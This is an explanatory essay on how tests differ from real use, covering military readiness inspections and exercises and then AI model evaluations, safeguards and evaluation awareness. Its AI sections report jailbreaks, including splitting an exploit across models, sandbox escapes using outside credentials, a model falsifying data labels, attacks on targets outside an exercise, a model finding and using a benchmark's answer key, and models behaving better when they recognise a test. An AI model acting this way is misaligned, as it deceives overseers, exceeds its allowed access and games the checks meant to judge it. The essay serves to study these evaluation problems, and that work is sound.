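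A surprise inspection is still only one trial. If a wing is ready on half of all days, a visit on a random day has an even chance of finding it ready. Surprise inspections are better for measuring the whole service. If the Air Force inspected 50 randomly chosen wings on random days, the share that passed would probably be within 14 percentage points of the true share. That would be a useful check on the ratings that commanders send in, though it would reveal little about any particular wing.

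Surprise does not make an inspection harder or longer. A wing that can launch its aircraft at short notice may still run out of engines in the third week of a war, and the inspection does not test it against an enemy jamming its radios. Surprise inspections also do not fix shortages. Pleus said that a failed inspection would be entirely the commander's fault, but in the same talk he said that the Air Force had to buy more parts so that mechanics could fix its aircraft. A commander cannot fix a shortage caused by the budget. If the Air Force punishes commanders for it anyway, they will have a reason to take parts from one aircraft to make another appear ready.

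### Eighteen Pumas

An exercise can run for days and wear out people and machines, so it can reveal faults that inspectors miss. In December 2022 a German army company took 18 Puma infantry fighting vehicles, which carry soldiers into battle and fight alongside them, to the army's firing centre. By the end of the exercise none of the 18 was operational. The company was due to join NATO's Very High Readiness Joint Task Force at the start of 2023, and that force must be able to react within 48 to 72 hours.

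The army had already certified this version of the Puma, after a failed first attempt in July 2020. The turret had often broken down in combat situations, the data links were unstable, and the radios had poor sound and short range, according to *Optimised*, an article by the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. The army and the manufacturers had about six months to fix these faults. After a second test in February 2021, the lights were "green", as the Bundeswehr put it in *The VJTF Puma armoured infantry fighting vehicle*. On 18 March the head of the army declared the vehicle and the soldiers' new electronic equipment fit to fight as a single system, as Rheinmetall, one of the manufacturers, announced in *German Army declares “System Panzergrenadier” fit to fight* (2021).

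The second test was mainly about tactics. It showed that the turret was now stable, the sights worked and the crews could talk to the soldiers outside. Technical and logistic testing, including whether the army could repair the vehicle on the battlefield, had only just started that February. "Fit to fight" was therefore a judgement about effectiveness, made while evidence about suitability was still coming in. The army needed an early decision so that the battalion could train for the task force, but that meant deciding without knowing how the vehicles would hold up in a long exercise.

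On 27 December 2022, the defence ministry defended its handling of the Puma by citing trials between March and June and an exercise at the firing centre in September. *Erklärung BMVg zu Pressemeldungen Schützenpanzer PUMA* (2022), the ministry's press statement, said that both crews and mechanics thought the September results showed a high level of reliability. Three months after that exercise, the same type of vehicle failed at the same kind of event. The September success was a poor predictor of performance in December, perhaps because the December exercise was harder or the vehicles had more wear by then.

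The division's commander wrote to the ministry that such faults had never occurred so often, according to DW's *Technical problems plague Germany's Puma armored vehicles* (2022), which cites the magazine Der Spiegel. A cable had caught fire in one driver's compartment, and at least two vehicles had turret defects. The ministry replied on 4 January in *Latest Status of the Schützenpanzer Puma* (2023) that most of the damage was small or medium, though some was more serious, and that industry had repaired every vehicle except one.

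Both accounts can be true. The fall to zero shows that the company could not have fought in its Pumas at that moment. If each vehicle had failed independently of the others, 18 failures out of 18 would imply, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that at least 85 per cent of such vehicles would fail in such an exercise. But breakdowns cluster in vehicles as they do in aircraft, so the figure is unreliable for the whole Puma fleet. The company's breakdowns could cluster in a war too, because its vehicles would still share mechanics and spare parts.

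The repairs show that most of the Puma's faults were fixable, which counts against scrapping it. But a small electronic fault that stops a vehicle from fighting makes it as useless in battle as a large one would, so the repair time matters more than the size of the damage. These repairs took until early January, and the task force had three days at most. They were also done at repair sites in Germany, with help from the manufacturers' staff. The ministry conceded that the Puma could currently operate only if the troops, the army's repair service, project managers and industry worked closely together. The F-35Bs aboard the Wasp similarly depended on their manufacturers.

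Germany still met its commitment. Two companies from another battalion took over with 28 Marders, a type of fighting vehicle that the Commissioner describes as more than 50 years old. Their soldiers had already trained on it for the mission. The original company was unready, but the force it belonged to had a workable substitute, so an assessment of either one would have been wrong if applied to the other. By mid-January, the chief of defence expected to send Pumas back to the task force in the first half of the year, once enough of them worked to equip one company, according to Reuters' *Puma fighting vehicle to return to key NATO mission in first half* (2023).

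An exercise also contradicted official assurances about Ajax, a British armoured vehicle. A defence minister told Parliament that, before the government announced that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, he had asked senior officials to confirm in writing that it was safe, and they did (Westminster Brief, *Ajax Armoured Vehicle*). On 22 November 2025, about 30 soldiers reported symptoms from noise and vibration during Exercise Titan Storm. The UK Defence Journal gives the number as 33 and adds that the Army halted the exercise. A parliamentary committee later said that the ministry had unrealistic expectations of how soldiers could operate the vehicle safely while those problems remained. If a vehicle is safe only when its crew follows a demanding routine, testers have to find out whether tired soldiers on an exercise will follow it.

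### Millennium Challenge 2002

The German and British armies let their exercises go badly and dealt with the consequences, but the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 stepped in when one side started to lose. The war game cost the Pentagon about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people that summer, some in live manoeuvres and many more through linked computer simulations. US Joint Forces Command ran it to try out new ideas about how American forces could use fast communications and precise weapons to defeat a regional power quickly.

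Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them. When the American fleet approached and issued an ultimatum, he attacked first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank more than a dozen warships within minutes, including an aircraft carrier.

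The organisers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. Joint Forces Command had advertised it as free play in which the opposing force could win, but the organisers later told Van Riper's side to leave some air-defence radars where the Americans could destroy them, and not to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper discovered that other officers were overriding his orders to his own staff, and he stepped down as commander partway through. He said afterwards that the exercise had become a script for an American victory, and that he mainly feared the Pentagon would now treat untested ideas as proven.

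The organisers said that they had not been running a contest. Thousands of real troops were waiting to rehearse a landing they had planned for months, and they had only a few days to do it. If the war had ended with the loss of the fleet, those troops would have gone home, and nobody would have learned anything about the later phases. The organisers also blamed the loss on the way they had combined the live and simulated parts. Peacetime rules had put the ships closer to the coast than a commander would have chosen in a war, and the simulation did not represent their defences properly. Senior officers denied that anybody had rigged the results.

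Restarting the game was defensible because the troops needed the practice. If the ships really were in artificial positions, the sinking was also weaker evidence about a real fleet than it looked. But once the organisers had stopped the enemy from shooting at the transport aircraft, the troops' safe arrival was no longer evidence that they would arrive safely in a war. Joint Forces Command eventually acknowledged in its own report that the constraints had grown until the outcome was scripted and an American win was certain.

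The organisers could have kept both kinds of value by recording two results: the outcome of free play, including the loss of the fleet and a list of possible flaws in the simulation, and the outcome of a training event that began by assuming the Americans had succeeded. The attack on the fleet was probably the most informative part of the exercise, because it was the only part where an intelligent opponent was free to choose the test.

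### What a training-centre rotation measures

The US Army trains its armoured brigades against a hard opponent at the National Training Center in the Californian desert. A regiment based there plays the enemy full-time and knows the terrain well. Lasers and computers record who would have been hit, and experienced observers follow the visiting brigade and review its mistakes with it. A visit, called a rotation, typically includes about two weeks in the field. Visiting brigades often lose, and the centre does not give them a simple pass or fail.

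All this makes a rotation a good way to learn, but it also makes the result hard to sum up. In late 2025 an armoured brigade said its rotation had "validated" its method. Strictly, validation means checking a test's results against what happens in real use, and a rotation is itself a test. At most, the brigade's claim could mean that the method had worked in the desert against this opponent.

Even that needs a measurement, such as how many of the brigade's tanks were still running on each day of the rotation, how long the brigade took to turn an order into an attack, or how many vehicles it lost for each enemy vehicle it destroyed. The brigade would also have to compare its figures with something, such as the results of a similar brigade that fought the same opponent in the old way. Without a comparison, nobody can separate the effects of the method from those of a talented commander or the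 months of training before the rotation. If the brigade's evidence is that its officers liked the method and completed their missions, the rotation supports only the claim that a brigade can work this way for two weeks in a desert.

A single comparison would not settle the matter either, because brigades differ and luck varies from battle to battle. The centre's staff are better placed than any visitor to make repeated comparisons, because they see brigade after brigade on the same ground. They could choose a few measures beforehand, record them every time and look for a difference over ten or twenty rotations.

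A good result from a rotation also goes out of date. Brigades try to keep crews together until the rotation ends, and many soldiers then change jobs. The brigade that the Army sends to war a year later may have the same name and tanks but many new crews.

### When certifications run out

The US Navy allows for this by putting expiry dates on its certifications. A ship's crew must qualify in each kind of work it may have to do, such as seamanship or air defence, and requalify after a set time. The dates help only if the Navy acts on them. In June and August 2017, two destroyers based in Japan, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. GAO told Congress that September that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June, up from 7 per cent two years earlier. More than two thirds of the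 expired certifications were at least five months out of date.

The Navy had kept these ships so busy that their schedules had no dedicated training periods, unlike those of ships based in the United States. When a ship's certifications lapsed, headquarters could approve a written risk-management plan, and the ship kept sailing. An admiral who needed a ship off Korea that week could see the consequences of holding it in port, but the consequences of another month without training were uncertain.

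When the certificates expired, the Navy no longer had current evidence that the crews were competent, and the crews had little time to practise. That was a reason to examine those ships more closely before sending them out again. GAO's figures do not prove that the lapses caused the collisions, because crews do not lose their skills the day a certificate expires, and most ships with expired certificates had no collision.

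An up-to-date certificate might not have been enough for the McCain. Several of the sailors steering or supervising were on temporary loan from a ship with different steering controls, and confusion over the controls led to the collision. A certification applies to the crew that took the test, and if sailors each stay three years and arrive at a steady rate, half of that crew will have left after eighteen months. A ship can also lose its best helmsman the day after it qualifies. It might therefore be better for a certification to expire on a fixed date or when a certain share of the key people have left, whichever comes first.

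To do that, the Navy would need to know who is aboard. In *Military Readiness*, GAO's March 2026 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Maurer (2026) said GAO had reported in September 2024 that the Navy did not track how many of the sailors assigned to a ship were unavailable for duty, for example because they were ill or on loan to another ship. The Navy's wider data on ship crews were also unreliable, so it lacked an accurate picture of gaps in skill and experience. GAO had made 11 recommendations about those data in April 2024, and the Navy still had to act on them in February 2026.

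Of the executive officers who answered a GAO survey, 63 per cent said it was at least moderately difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors assigned to their ships. The services also set yearly goals for the share of their aircraft fit to fly a mission. According to the same testimony, the Army's Chinook transport helicopter missed its goal every year from 2015 to 2024, and the Air Force's C-130J transport met its goal only once. Only two trained technicians were available for one kind of maintenance on the B-2 bomber. If one of them retires, the bomber force becomes less ready even though its aircraft, crews and certificates stay the same.

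GAO looks for problems, so its testimony is not a balanced sample of the American forces. Some of the missed goals may have been too ambitious. By Maurer's count, the Pentagon had yet to fully carry out more than 150 of nearly 200 recommendations, but that total mixes serious gaps with minor paperwork. The finding about crew data matters more than the total, because headquarters uses such data to check what commanders report. If the Navy doesn't know which sailors are missing from a ship, it can't tell whether the crew that earned a certificate is the one going to sea.

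## How does the AI system tested before release differ from the one people use?

People usually use an AI model as part of a product, which combines the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) with safeguards, tools and instructions. Before release, evaluators often test a different combination, sometimes with an earlier version of the weights. A developer could test exactly what it releases, because the weights are a computer file and every copy is identical.

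### One evaluation, step by step

In September 2026 the American company Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, blocks many biology and cybersecurity requests that could help an attacker. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published at the same time, describes how the company tested them.

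Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Most tests used the final snapshot. The experts who probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier, helpful-only version, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer.

The tasks followed from Anthropic's written safety policies, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model crosses the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. As a harmless substitute for weapon design, one exercise gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Each team had a biologist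 and a specialist in using AI. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general biologists. This suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the general biologists lacked, although five teams are a very small sample.

A test also sets the model's scaffold, tools and time. In one task, the model received measurements of an unknown property of some RNA sequences. It had to predict the measurements for other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. It worked in an isolated software environment with standard scientific programs and a graphics processor, and had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Evaluators ran the task eight times and compared the results with those of 57 skilled people who had spent two to three hours on it. The model's prediction score was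 above the 90th percentile of that group.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access for ten business days to study whether the model could automate AI research. It ran three tasks of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

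Anthropic's last step was to decide whether to release the model, and it did not rely on any single score. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic treated it as having crossed the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one, mainly because experts found that it had few new ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable model.

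For AI research, the main evidence was that Anthropic's staff had used the model in their daily work and did not think it could replace them, especially the senior staff. This was the closest thing in the process to an operational test, because they were doing real work with it. But the people who used and judged the model worked for its developer. Anthropic had stopped running its older automated tests of research ability because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

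The results still left much room for judgement. In a test of running online influence campaigns, for example, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher level of danger. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. Anthropic disclosed the score and its reasons are good, but weapon testers at a scoring conference also have good reasons for most of the failures they exclude. Developers could avoid the suspicion that they are explaining away bad results by stating beforehand which results they would treat as evidence of danger.

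### What people use instead

| Element | Typical of the tests | Typical of use |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The final snapshot, or an earlier one | The released weights, until the next update |
| Safeguards | Often reduced or off | On, and revised after release |
| Scaffold and tools | Fixed by the evaluators | Chosen by the user |
| Time | Usually hours | From seconds to days |
| Users | Experts and automated programs | Anyone |
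| Copies | Mostly separate attempts | Sometimes many working together |

The biggest difference is the safeguards. Anthropic tested the model's hacking ability only as Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off. In one test, it wrote 245 working exploits in 250 attempts against the part of the Firefox 147 browser that runs JavaScript. If a member of the public asks Fable 5.1 to do the same, a separate program that screens requests, called a classifier, will normally flag the request and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore judged Fable 5.1 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8 and published no separate scores for it. The test target was also easier than a real browser because it lacked the sandbox, which is meant to contain an attack. Most of these exploits would probably not have taken over a user's computer on their own.

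Anthropic did test some features of the public product. It sent harmful requests to the bare model and to the model on its consumer website, which had an almost final version of the instructions it receives there. The model handled the requests better with the instructions. But Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring that it applies to real users.

A product can change within days of its release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. By 11 June it had rewritten the description of one safeguard, which now sent certain requests to an Opus model, and had deleted a footnote about the model's behaviour under the earlier safeguard. In November it released Fable 5.2, whose classifiers blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug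 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Someone who asked the same security question before and after that release may have received answers from two different models.

The weights can also change between the test and the release. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR tested an early version of the 5.2 model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Zvi thinks Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its safety policy, but offers no direct evidence. Testing the stronger version was the cautious choice for judging danger, but a customer who relied on the same test would overestimate how well the released model does research.

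A model with the same weights can perform differently if a product lets it do more computing. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that works on a problem along several lines at once. According to the website 4o4-ai, OpenAI generally applied the ordinary version's safety results to Pro, and tested Pro separately only where the extra computing could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

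### Other people's tools, other models, other copies

Evaluators can hold most of these conditions steady, but they cannot control what users add. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the abilities of the most advanced models depend on context, prompting, tools and the other systems they work with. The RNA task shows the effect of context. In a second condition, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, along with 24 hours and two million tokens, and it improved on every measure. A laboratory with its own records of failed attempts could presumably give a model similar help.

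Users can also combine models. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, its testers split an attack into innocent-looking pieces, such as an explanation of a type of fault or a small utility program. In four of those sessions, a second, weaker model supplied the steps that turned the pieces into a working exploit.

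How the tested system differs from the one people use depends on what the evaluator counts as part of the system. Fable 5.1 passed when tested as a single product, but an attacker can use it together with a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without help, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. Testers could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks on its own.

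Large numbers of copies are even harder to test. Anthropic's card includes some tests of several agents working together, but the longest runs in the biology tests gave one agent 24 hours. Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* reports that, in one of Anthropic's examples, more than a thousand Fable 5.2 agents spent eight days building an operating system, or about 8,000 agent-days if all of them worked throughout. Agents in such a group can check one another's work but can also pass on one another's mistakes, and running one agent eight times separately reveals neither effect.

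All these comparisons assume that the model's weights stay fixed while people use it, as they generally do in current products. A chatbot that remembers a user's name looks it up without changing its weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers what would happen if a model updated its weights as it worked. A coding assistant might, for example, learn from whether users seem satisfied. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant would gradually learn to give way. After six months, it might help people it would have refused when it was tested, even though nobody had attacked it or decided to change it.

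If a model kept learning after release, its test results would go out of date, which would make it more like a military unit than a weapon. Repeating the tests would only partly help, because the model might learn from them how to pass. The Initiative suggests logging what the model has learned and limiting how far it may drift before it must be retested. It also thinks the most advanced models are still a long way from learning like this at scale, so this is a problem to prepare for rather than a fault in present tests.

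### Why testers want models without safeguards

The main government tester in the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), often receives models that the public will never use. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to its announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

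The arrangement is voluntary, and in May CAISI had no permanent basis in law. In August the White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). More than a month later, the White House had not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

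CAISI wants to find the most help a model could give an attacker. Safeguards would interfere with this test, because a model that refuses a task looks much like one that can't do it. Safeguards can also fail after release, or be removed by someone who steals the model's weights.

Favourable conditions make a weapon demonstration weak evidence of operational readiness, but they make a test of an AI system's dangerous abilities more cautious. If a model without safeguards can't help make a weapon even with good tools and expert users, an ordinary user of the protected product is unlikely to do better. Failure under these conditions is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, just as failing an easy demonstration is strong evidence against a weapon, but in the model's case the failure is reassuring.

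When the unprotected model succeeds, however, the test doesn't show how dangerous the product is. Someone has to attack the safeguards separately, and even failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. VnEconomy's *Anthropic công bố mô hình AI thuộc dòng Mythos* reports that Anthropic had testers attack Fable 5 for more than 1,000 hours before its release, and that they found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all the protections at once. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that the US government made Anthropic withdraw the model three days after the release because of a jailbreak. The two facts are compatible, because a jailbreak need not be universal. Zvi also thought it obvious that determined experts can jailbreak any model.

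Results from the two kinds of test can't reliably be multiplied to give an overall success rate, because they aren't independent. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of attackers and the bare model would help 90 per cent of the rest to succeed, multiplying gives a success rate of 0.9 per cent. That figure could be too high, because Trajectory's testers got their pieces past the safeguards by hiding the goal from the model, which made the model less useful to them. It could also be too low, because people who can get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to succeed with whatever help they get. Only a test of the whole protected system, with realistic attackers, would show whether the figure is too high or too low.

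Some tests use unrealistic conditions to reveal a model's tendencies. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often Mythos 5.2 would escape when customers use it, because most of their tasks can be completed without escaping and containment is stronger.

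### When evaluators don't try hard enough

The cautious reasoning behind these tests works only if evaluators draw out the model's full capabilities. Weak elicitation makes the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

Small changes in how evaluators prompt a model can affect its score. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 of 16 possible flags, each marking a stage of the attack. When evaluators added an automatic message telling it to keep trying whenever it gave up early, the average rose to 12.61. In the biology tests, even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic does not believe this changed its conclusions. Anthropic also acknowledges that better prompting and scaffolds partly correct the model's weaknesses, and that even experienced researchers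 find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model.

Users may also make more attempts at a task than evaluators do. If a model fails a task eight times, the evaluator can rule out only success rates above 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 43 per cent chance of failing all eight attempts. A user who can recognise a correct answer may try a hundred times with the same model, and will almost certainly get one. The model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

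A developer that reports a weakness should therefore describe how hard it tried to overcome it. In what it called a preliminary assessment, METR spent ten business days testing Mythos 5.1 on three tasks. It noticed that the model was weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at tasks with a clear score, but it probably didn't have enough time or tasks to find the best way of prompting it.

### A leaderboard entry and a video

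Developers may gain from a low score in safety tests, but they want a high one in marketing, so they have a reason to show a version or setting that most customers won't get.

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and announced that one of them, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The version on the leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

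Meta had called the leaderboard version experimental in its announcement. A spokesperson said the company tried many custom variants. A Meta executive denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves, and updated its rules to make entries fairer and easier to reproduce.

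Later that month, researchers at Cohere and several universities reported that Meta had tried 27 private variants on the site before the launch. Choosing among variants is a normal part of product development, but if all 27 were equally good, chance alone would make the best score about two standard errors too high on average. The site can remove this bias by discarding the votes from the selection stage and starting a new count. That would not fix the larger problem, that the model people could download was not the one visitors had voted on.

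In Google's case, the difference was in how the model was used, not in which version was used. On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which a person drew pictures and made hand gestures while the model seemed to watch and reply aloud in real time. Google had instead given the model still images and written prompts. For example, the model appeared to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from gestures alone, but Google had given it three pictures of a hand and a written hint that they showed a game.

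A note under the video disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. A separate article for developers, published the same day, gave the real prompts. A Google researcher replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were genuine and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. That defence supports the claim that the model could recognise pictures in at least some cases, but not the impression most viewers took away, that it could follow live events and hold a conversation about them. Unlike LMArena, a marketing video has no entry rules to tighten afterwards.

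Meta and Google both disclosed the essential fact where few people would look. Readers of more recent announcements need to look in the same places. For example, the operating system that the Fable 5.2 agents built shows only that such a result is possible, unless Anthropic also publishes how many such projects it started, how much its engineers intervened and how well the system runs. Anthropic's figures on finding software faults are more balanced. Mythos 5.2 clearly beat Opus 5.5 in one test, by 89.6 per cent to 81.3, but Anthropic also published a test in which the two scored about the same.

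### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its performance in the real world an "evaluation gap". The gap arises partly because many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to. For example, a model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Even a sound benchmark may not predict behaviour in use, and testers can't foresee every way in which a model may fail. Researchers have bypassed some models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

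Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment on tone, which Meta had also adjusted for the leaderboard. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford further trained each of five language models on replies they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions, on subjects such as trivia, conspiracy theories and medicine, where they could check the answers.

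Models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, making errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. The difference was larger when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief. On standard benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals. Models trained to sound colder did not become unreliable in the same way, so the extra training alone did not cause the errors.

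Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only after release. This experiment supports the narrower conclusion that standard benchmarks can miss errors, because the researchers found the errors in a laboratory by asking questions those benchmarks leave out. A developer that adjusts a model's tone after its main tests could ask the same questions of the final version before release.

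## Do AI models behave the same way when they are being tested?

Even if a developer asks the final version of a model all the right questions, the answers show only how it behaves in a test. Many recent models can recognise tests, and some behave differently when they do. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. A model that picks up on the style of an exam question and responds differently is evaluation-aware in this sense, whether or not it is conscious.

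Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as more models learn to tell tests from real use. The risk depends on how often a model recognises a test and whether it then behaves differently. Most published figures cover only how often models recognise tests.

### What a model says

The easiest way to check whether a model recognizes a test is to read its answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and count the remarks about being tested. Such remarks were still news in October 2025, when Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told researchers it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening".

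In some tests, AI models often mention in their reasoning that they are being evaluated. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days with a nearly final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high setting for reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting, perhaps partly because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention evaluation.

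These remarks limited what Apollo could conclude. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a much lower rate than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, good or bad.

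The rate also depends on the test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite a rate of roughly 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. A model may also be able to recognise tests without doing so unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore examined both whether models can tell tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. They placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and watched for sabotage of safety research.

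Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any recognition that it doesn't write down. An overview on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as if it recognised a test, with no trace of this in its chain of thought.

### What its internal representations indicate

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it recognizes a test without saying so. As a model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to translate activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes an explanation of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the explanation alone. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, so the explanations have to carry information about the activation.

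Anthropic applied the method to a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. The explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16 per cent of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, they showed such signs on 26 per cent of problems. The rate was below 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude's website with users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

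The low rate in real conversations suggests the method rarely raises false alarms there. But Anthropic compared coding tests with conversations on many subjects, so part of the gap could come from the subject matter. Real coding work would make a better comparison.

The explanations can also be wrong. They sometimes include details that aren't in the text, which researchers can catch by rereading it. False claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them in other ways. The technical paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that Anthropic did this when it found unstated evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6.

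Anthropic also tried the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation. An auditor with access to the explanations identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent without them. The explanations evidently contain real information, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time.

A more recent figure uses a stricter definition. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These two figures can be meaningfully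 compared with each other, but not with the 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, because the tests and definitions differ.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed when it recognised that it was being tested. Recognition might be harmless if the model points out that a scenario looks artificial and then carries on as usual. It would be more worrying if the model behaved well only because it had recognised the test.

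### Whether behaviour changes

The best evidence comes from experiments that change only whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue aims covertly. The models then took fewer covert actions in tests, but they also reasoned more about their situation. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being evaluated and decreased when they introduced it. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the models recognizing the test.

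When researchers weakened the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, it misbehaved more often. A similar intervention made another model mention tests less but had little effect on its misbehaviour.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, these results are much weaker evidence that it would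 attack real targets.

The Institute did not yet know whether this was true and was running further experiments. It also noted that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks its environment is simulated can still do harm if it is mistaken.

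Ability scores can be too high for a similar reason. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that some questions came from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and then found and used the answer key. Its answers to those questions did not show how well it would research a customer's question, which has no answer key.

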